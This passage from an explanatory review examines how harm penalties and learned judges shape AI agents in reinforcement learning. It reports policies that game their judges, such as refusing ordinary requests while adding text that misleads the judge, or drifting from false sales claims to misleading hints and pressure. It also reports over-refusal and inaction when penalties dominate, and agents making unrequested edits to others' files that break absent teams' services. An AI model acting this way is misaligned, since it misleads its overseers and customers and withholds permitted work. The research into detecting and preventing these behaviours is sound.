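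| Source of the penalty | Violations caught | Flags that were correct | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that changes with the policy | 100% | 94% | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 100% | 94% | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The paper concludes that a learned critic "relocates the hack", meaning that the policy games the critic instead of the task, but these figures indicate that the policy failed to learn. A policy that had gamed the critic would show few flags and many violations. Here the critic flagged every violation, so at 0.94 violations per episode and 94% correct flags, it raised about one flag per episode. The policy kept incurring the penalty and completed no tasks, and a developer would have seen this failure in the log.

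The researchers blame the critic's false alarms, since freezing the critic made no difference. Their "6%" is the share of flags that were wrong. The share of harmless actions that were flagged was probably much lower. For example, it would be about 0.7% in an episode with one violation and nine harmless actions.

Random errors at that rate should have very little effect. The outcome reward gave no signal at the start, so the critic's verdict was almost the whole reward. Rad and colleagues analysed this situation. In their model, a critic that catches every harmful action and flags at most 6% of harmless ones slows training by about 6%. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which judges with at least 92% accuracy improved a policy, and this critic was at least 94% accurate. In another experiment, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3 to 4.7 percentage points.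 But those experiments involved single answers, and the survey found no training studies of checkers for agents.

If false alarms were the cause, the critic probably flagged the same harmless actions repeatedly. Suppose all eight attempts in a group break one rule, and the critic also wrongly flags a harmless action in one of them. With the fixed rule, the eight penalties are equal and cancel out. With the critic, dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives the wrongly flagged attempt an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. Random mistakes would cancel out over many groups, but if the critic usually flagged a necessary step, such as asking for an account number, training would steadily suppress that step. This is only a possible explanation, which the researchers could have tested by adding false alarms to the fixed rule, first at random and then always on the same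 action, much as the code-training benchmark flipped the verdicts of an exact detector.

The rule's result is also less reliable than its averages make it look. Three runs give a mean success of 0.33 with a spread of 0.47 when one always succeeds and the other two never do. The spread in violations likewise implies that one run ended with around 0.9 or 1 per episode, about as many as with the critic. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the rule was decisive on every run. Two runs with few violations, and perhaps one that learned the task, are some evidence for the rule, but they don't establish that rules work and critics fail.

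Elsewhere, the self-critic detected violations that were evident from the text of an action but missed nearly all those that depended on earlier steps, such as overwriting a file without having read it. Neither giving it the rules nor making it larger helped. A policy could exploit this gap, but the customer-service comparison cannot show whether it would, because the critic missed no violations there.

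### Agents that stop trying

The clearest example of the inaction trap in these experiments involves errors in proofs. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. The researchers first wrote down the easiest way to game each of five training signals. They then trained the model three times with each signal.

When the policy was penalized for steps that caused an error and got no reward for finishing the proof, the easiest way to avoid the penalty was not to attempt steps. Its success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. The worked model predicts this because the ceiling on λ is proportional to the value of success. When success earns nothing, the ceiling is zero, so any penalty that honest attempts sometimes incur makes doing nothing the best option.

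When the researchers added a credit for progress to the penalty, two of the three runs still collapsed and the third reached perfect success. No run collapsed under the three signals without a penalty. The most consistent of these was a credit for progress that the policy received only if it finished the proof. The researchers therefore recommend combining a penalty with both an outcome reward and a credit for the compliant action. The credit for the compliant action serves a similar purpose to the charge for non-pitches in the sales example.

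Credits carry their own risks. In a bug-fixing experiment, an 8-billion-parameter agent could earn credits for running tests and making edits that could be checked. In two runs, it ended up running tests about 8 and 13 times per episode but fixed essentially no bugs. The researchers present this as better engineering discipline, but an agent collecting credits would do the same. They acknowledge that the reward itself explains part of the increase, and they consider the fall in penalised behaviour, such as editing without testing, better evidence. In the file-handling tasks, episodes became bloated and over-compliant when the extra signals were left on after the policy had mastered the work. Phasing the signals out prevented this.

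Credits also cannot teach an action that the policy never tries. In another task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, and no combination of rewards changed that. After one demonstration of the correct sequence, the model succeeded on every new task.

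### When the harm depends on what the customer wanted

Some failures break no rule. An airline agent can follow every procedure and still change the wrong flight, because whether a permitted change is harmful depends on what the customer asked for. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated airline conversations and tried three sets of rules.

General rules about the order of actions, such as confirming before acting, made the agent worse. It could always comply by never making a risky change, and within a few rounds of training it had stopped making them. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem because a correct change requires that step anyway. A third set covered forbidden changes, such as altering a basic-economy ticket or charging a card that was not in the customer's profile. This set nearly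 matched the best result from training on the outcome alone, but on average neither of the two better sets beat outcome-only training. Even a perfect rulebook would define only which changes are allowed, and the agent still had to choose the one the customer wanted, which was the remaining difficulty.

A self-critic was better than the rules at detecting failures that came from misunderstanding the customer, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. But when the researchers used the same critic as a training reward, the agent's score on the task went from 0.01 to 0.00 over 20 rounds. The score rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the third set of rules, and from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome alone.

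An F1 of 0.63 can beat the alternative and still be too low for training. A critic with that score might, for example, miss 37% of failures and be wrong in 37% of its flags. If half of all conversations fail, it flags 63% of the failures and 37% of the successes, a ratio of 1.7. That is close to the 1.5 of the poor judge in the worked model, where no penalty weight produced honest sales. A person reading flagged conversations can discard the false alarms, but training acts on every flag.

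The collapse does not show that the policy learned to exploit its critic either. The published comparison reports only the real results, so we can't tell whether the critic's scores improved as those results got worse. An agent that had stopped serving customers would produce the same figures.

### A learned judge that did reduce harm

These critics were small models judging themselves, and the results don't carry over to every learned judge. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained three open models to use tools safely, with a separate language model as the judge. The policy makes four attempts at each task, and the judge compares them in pairs, picking the safer and more appropriate attempt in each. An attempt earns a point for a win and half a point for a tie. The rest of the reward depends only on format and length, so completing the task affects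 the reward only through the judge's comparisons.

They then tested the models on AgentHarm, which they had not used in training. This benchmark pairs malicious requests to agents with matching harmless ones.

| Model | Harm score | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
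| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

Training halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Most of the reduction came from refusing more malicious requests, since the harm score on those it still attempted fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. Phi-4 was overcautious before training, refusing 43% of harmless requests. Training with the same judge made it less cautious, more than halving that share but also raising its harm score.

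Having the judge compare attempts seems to matter. When it instead scored each of Qwen2.5-7B's attempts separately, the harm score was 0.14 and the model refused 79% of malicious requests. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the timing of refusals. An agent that refuses at once and one that gives up after opening a sensitive page may get similar scores, while a direct comparison separates them.

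### Penalising harmful favours

Describing a penalty in an agent's instructions can also change its behaviour, without any training. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested this with pairs of agents that shared a code repository. Each agent had its own task and could edit only its own files. One agent needed a change to a file the other owned, and was supposed to request it from a reviewer. When the reviewer stopped responding, the owner often made the change anyway, as a favour.

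Some tasks were traps: the obvious change would break an absent team's service, but a safe alternative existed. The tests the agents could run did not reveal the damage. In the penalty condition, the researchers told the agents in their instructions that everyone would lose 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team, and showed them a running record of their losses. The researchers did not update the model, GPT-6 Luna, so any improvement came from its response to the instructions and the record.

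The share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The last two columns below are calculated from these two shares. In the other two conditions, agents faced no penalty but received a report on what their previous changes had broken. The detailed report also identified the edit responsible.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Safe favours per 100 tasks |
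|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 44 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 54 |
| Basic report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61 |
| Detailed report | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, mostly by making the agents' help safer. If the agents had helped less often but just as carelessly, harmful favours would have fallen only from 34 to 31 per 100 tasks. In one task, the owner had originally raised a page-size limit for every service from 100 to 1,000. With the penalty, the owner instead added a separate setting for the agent that needed the larger size. The penalty also prevented some safe help. In a task about how long to keep logs, the owner had originally made a harmless change, but with the penalty it only endorsed the proposal and left the file unchanged.

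One apparent improvement may not be real. An agent needed a larger share of a message queue's capacity, and giving it more would have slowed the queue for others. With the penalty, the owner also raised the total capacity in the settings file from 1,200 to 1,680, and the absent team's tests passed. Choudhury and colleagues point out that raising the declared capacity does not show that the extra capacity exists. If it did not, the recorded penalty would be zero even though real users waited longer.

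The reports prevented about as much harm as the penalty, and they increased help, while the penalty reduced it. Knowing what had broken may therefore have mattered more than losing points, especially since the penalty record gave only the number of failed tests. Each condition covered 200 tasks with a single model, so small differences between conditions are weak evidence.

Hard rules had cruder effects in a related experiment that mixed traps with harmless tasks. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer cut the favour rate from 86% to 61%, but the share that did harm stayed at about 44%. Owners saw the requests in the shared channel and acted on them anyway. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed ended the favours, but the agents that depended on them then completed none of their tasks. In a smaller test where the reviewer stayed available throughout, there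 were also no favours, but those agents completed 93% of their tasks.

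## Signs of the failure in training records

A training record contains the policy's reward, the judge's flags and some sample outputs, but no direct measure of harm. Developers therefore have to look for indirect signs that the penalty has stopped working, and each of these signs can also appear when the penalty still works.

### A rising training score and a falling independent one

The most direct sign that the policy is exploiting its judge is that the judge's score keeps rising while the score from a stronger scorer not used in training falls.

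*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, measured this pattern. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of outputs. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model to score the results.

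The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the training score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. In both, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n outputs and the reward model picks one, without further training. The constant α reflects the early gain from optimisation, and β reflects how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain is gone by 25 nats. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

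Larger reward models and more labels improved the gold score, but a KL penalty did not. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

A gap between the training score and the gold score does not prove that the policy is exploiting its judge. Suppose the training score is true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Outputs then score highly partly because they are good and partly because of noise, so true quality rises on average only half as fast as the score. The gap widens even though the outputs keep improving. Such noise cannot make true quality fall, so a falling gold score is much stronger evidence of exploitation than a gap. But the stronger scorer that produces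 the gold score may have its own faults, such as penalizing a harmless change in style.

### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar test with language-model judges. They used scores from 0 to 9 given by a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to train judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. They then trained three small policies against these judges.

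Most policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but their gold scores fell. This happened at every judge size, although larger judges delayed it. Liu and colleagues also trained one policy against the largest of these judges with KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the judge at every weight.

When the researchers used reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted this difference, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason (85.9 versus 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

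However, the rising gold score did not reflect better outputs. The researchers read over 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it refused ordinary requests, such as writing an essay on good habits, and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The same tactic misled the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, which preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

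The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, so they may have inherited its blind spots. When the researchers skipped that stage of training, the usual gap returned. Weaker reasoning judges also failed to prevent hacking. A second scorer is therefore more useful if it has different information from the first.

The one clue in the training record was that the gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had found the trick. A policy can also improve suddenly by learning something useful, so a jump doesn't prove reward hacking, but it is a reason to read the outputs.

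### Over-refusal and fixed templates

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They used hand-written rules as rewards, not learned penalties, but their measures would work for either. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, labelled replies as hacked or not and graded them from 0 to 10.

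Despite its name, their "reward-oracle gap" is the average change in this independent grade from before to after reinforcement learning. A negative value means the replies got worse. The table compares two rewards, one based mainly on whether the model refused and one that also compared its reply with a reference answer.

| Reward | Model parameters | Hacked replies | Average change in grade | Replies that got worse |
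|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 32 billion | 18.3% | −0.64 | 54.9% |
| With reference answer | 2 billion | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| With reference answer | 4 billion | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| With reference answer | 8 billion | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| With reference answer | 32 billion | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

With the reference answer, the average grade never fell, but at least a quarter of replies got worse at every size. These figures depend on the grader, which is also a model and may be biased.

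Yao and colleagues also calculated the share of hacked replies among those that earned more reward than the model's earlier reply to the same prompt. In several settings this share was higher than the share among all replies, which shows that the reward favoured hacked replies. Yao and colleagues also take it as proof that training actively creates failures, but the earlier replies were not labelled and might have been just as bad. Labelling both replies would show whether the model had moved from a good reply to a hacked one.

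One pattern was over-refusal. The refusal-only reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gave 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing. If more than a third of the requests were risky, a model that could not tell the two apart would score higher by refusing everything than by answering everything. In the main training set, 234 of 649 requests (36%) were risky.

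Yao and colleagues count unnecessary refusals as hacking, but if true harm falls, these refusals are more like the inaction trap. Refusals can also increase because developers have adopted stricter rules or because users are sending riskier requests. Testing every checkpoint on the same harmless requests rules out riskier requests as the cause.

The other pattern was the fixed template, where a policy gives almost the same reply to every prompt. In a stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other replies lost a point. Across three training algorithms and three model sizes, the grader labelled between 45% and 68% of replies as hacked. The reward strongly favoured this behaviour, so the test does not show how common templates are in normal training. Developers can look for templates by counting near-identical replies, but some repetition is deliberate, such as a standard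 message with a crisis helpline number.

### Length, stock phrases and unusual representations

Growing reply length is another warning sign, because reward models often favour longer replies even when they are no more helpful. But longer replies can also be better. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that training with one judge led Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long. The model also correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. A developer can check whether independent grades still improve among replies of similar length.

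Stock phrases, like the reassurances reported in Constitutional AI, are easy to count, but they may come from a required disclaimer or from the example replies that developers trained the model on before reinforcement learning. If a phrase was rare when reinforcement learning began and becomes more common as the reward rises, the judge is a more likely cause.

Hacked replies may also look unusual inside the reward model, which turns each reply into a list of numbers before scoring it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained reward models to keep only the information in this list that helps predict people's preferences. They then measured how far each reply was from those the model wrote before reinforcement learning:

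distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here, s is the list for one reply, μ is the average list for the earlier replies, and Σ describes how those lists vary. If each list held a single number, the distance would be how many standard deviations s is from μ.

Across four language models and fifteen datasets, replies that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked were much further from the average of ordinary replies than other replies were. Miao and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the share of outliers during training. They count a reply as an outlier if, for example, fewer than 1% of ordinary replies should be that far from the average.

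A policy that has learned something useful may also write replies unlike its earlier ones. A small lie in an otherwise ordinary sales pitch might not stand out, especially since GPT-4 was looking for common types of hacking. The pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so developers would need to train this special kind of reward model. Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty, which rewards the policy for replies that look normal to the reward model. Developers who do the same should not rely on the outlier share alone.

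### Falling judge accuracy

Developers can track the judge's accuracy by having people label a sample of outputs at several points in a run. Accuracy fell, for example, in the Qwen3-4B runs where cheating became dominant. Yue and Vance found a related effect when they compared judges after training. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because training had made the policy repeat the mistakes its judge missed.

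On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had mostly memorised wrong answers to specific questions. A test on new prompts alone could therefore miss most of the effect. A misleading phrase that works for many products would be more likely to carry over to new prompts.

The judge's accuracy can also fall because more of the outputs are harmful, even if the judge is no worse than before. Suppose it catches 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is 92.5% if 10% of outputs are harmful, but 82.5% if half are. Tracking the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately makes it clear whether the judge has become worse.

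The detection rate can fall even while training is reducing harm. In the worked model where hints replaced outright lies, it had more than halved by time 6, because the penalty removed the easily detected lies first. At that point, a developer could tell that the run was going well only by counting the harm itself.

### What averages can hide

Yue and Vance analysed 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers made the judges stricter.

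At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. The 750 training questions included twelve that Llama had answered correctly about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about former-state capitals that it had answered correctly before training. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased those answers.

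To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the questions about capitals of former states when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were.

Overall accuracy and abstention rates looked normal beside those of models trained with random rejections. Models trained with the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with an equally strict random grader. At the strictest setting, a comparison with the untrained model would have shown a problem, because Llama's overall score on the main question set fell from 80.7 to 69.0. At a milder setting, the score did not fall with two of the judges. Llama scored 81 to 82 but still refused about 40% of the former-state capitals it knew.

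Using several judges did not help because they had similar doubts. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and models trained on that vote lost at least 85% of the category.

The study concerns factual questions, not harm. The equivalent for a harm penalty would be a judge that wrongly flags most harmless requests of one kind, teaching the policy to refuse them all. The researchers tried a refusal task once, and the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories, so it is still unknown whether this happens. Their advice is still easy to apply to a harm judge. Developers can have the judge score outputs they know to be good before training and count its rejections by kind, then count refusals by kind after training.

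### Checking the environment as well as the transcript

An agent that changes files or websites can do harm that its transcript does not reveal. For example, it might email a presentation to a group the user named, and the transcript might not show that the group includes someone outside the company. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) therefore used two judges. One was given the transcript, and the other was given read-only tools to inspect the environment afterwards. An episode counted as harmful if either judge reported harm.

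On two of the three test sets, the transcript judge and the environment judge together detected 94% of confirmed harms, compared with 53% for the transcript judge alone. These figures exclude episodes where either judge gave no verdict, and on one set the environment judge gave none in 26 of 75 episodes. On the third set, the two judges together detected 77% and the transcript judge alone 67%, but adding the environment judge raised the number of false alarms from 6 to 15 in 86 harmless episodes.

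Each judge found harms that the other missed. The environment judge could find stolen data in an unexpected folder, while the transcript judge could see an agent obey a malicious instruction that left no lasting change. Giving a single judge both sources worked less well than combining the two judges' verdicts, though the difference was small on two of the three sets. On the third, the single judge made about half as many tool calls as the judge without the transcript. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge given an account of what happened stops checking for itself.

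They used these judges to evaluate agents, not to train them. In the worked model, a penalty needs a high ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate. On the third test set, adding the environment judge lowered this ratio from 9.6 to 4.4, because the false-alarm rate rose by a larger factor than the detection rate. The pair of judges may therefore be better suited to audits, where people can discard false alarms, than to training.

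Another way to find hidden misconduct is to plant opportunities for it and automatically record when an agent uses them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this in text games by planting exploitable bugs and files that contained the solution. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of trials, so a clean result on one kind of test is weak evidence about another. The tests covered finished models, not training runs. Some recorded hacks could also reflect curiosity, because opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent does not use the solution.

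### An audit of one training run

In this invented example, a company audits 600 steps of its sales agent's training. Every 200 steps, it saves a copy of the policy and has that copy write pitches for the same 1,000 products. Without seeing the judge's flags, staff compare each pitch with the product description and record the type of any harm. For simplicity, no pitch contains more than one type of harm.

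The judge catches 90% of false claims but only 10% of misleading hints. It never flags pressure on customers, such as telling them they would be fools to wait, because its instructions do not mention it.

| Pitches per 1,000 | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 300 | 330 | 400 | 450 |
| Flagged by the judge | 154 | 44 | 29 | 34 |
| False claims | 150 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
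| Misleading hints | 30 | 50 | 120 | 180 |
| Pressure | 20 | 30 | 70 | 110 |
| All harmful pitches | 200 | 110 | 200 | 300 |
| Harmful pitches flagged | 138 | 32 | 21 | 27 |

The training log contains only the first two rows. Over the whole run, sales rise by half and flags fall by more than three quarters. The audit shows that the penalty worked at first, nearly halving harm by step 200. By step 400, harm is back at its starting level, so the run meets the definition of reward hacking. By step 600, harm is 50% above its starting level.

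The overall detection rate falls from 69% to 9%, even though the judge detects each type as well as it did at the start. Staff who read only flagged pitches would miss most of the harmful pitches. At step 600, 27 of the 34 flagged pitches are harmful, as are 273 of the 966 unflagged ones.

The sample also has to be large enough. With 1,000 pitches, a harm rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the rise after step 200 is clear. With 100 pitches, the margin would be about 8 points, and the same rise could be due to chance.

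The company should also check which products the agent avoids pitching. Suppose the agent writes 50 non-pitches per 1,000 products at both the start and the end of training. Among the 40 medical devices, though, non-pitches rise from 2 to 30 because the judge often flagged honest descriptions of these devices. The overall rate stays the same because the agent writes fewer non-pitches for everything else.

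The company needs a second run without the penalty to find out what the penalty caused. If pressure rises just as much in that run, the penalty failed to cover pressure but did not cause the increase. If hints reach only 60 per 1,000 without the penalty, compared with 180 with it, the penalty probably pushed the agent from false claims towards hints.

Staff could have found both gaps before training by writing 50 misleading hints and 50 high-pressure pitches and giving them to the judge. The judge would have caught about five of the hints and none of the pitches. Such a test covers only the harms that staff think of, so they still need to read ordinary outputs.

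In this example, the company should return to the copy from step 200, instruct the judge to penalize hints and pressure too, and correct the judge's false alarms on medical devices. It should then repeat the audit as training continues, in case the agent finds other wording that the new judge misses. Raising λ instead would not reduce the pressure and would give the agent more reason to avoid selling medical devices.
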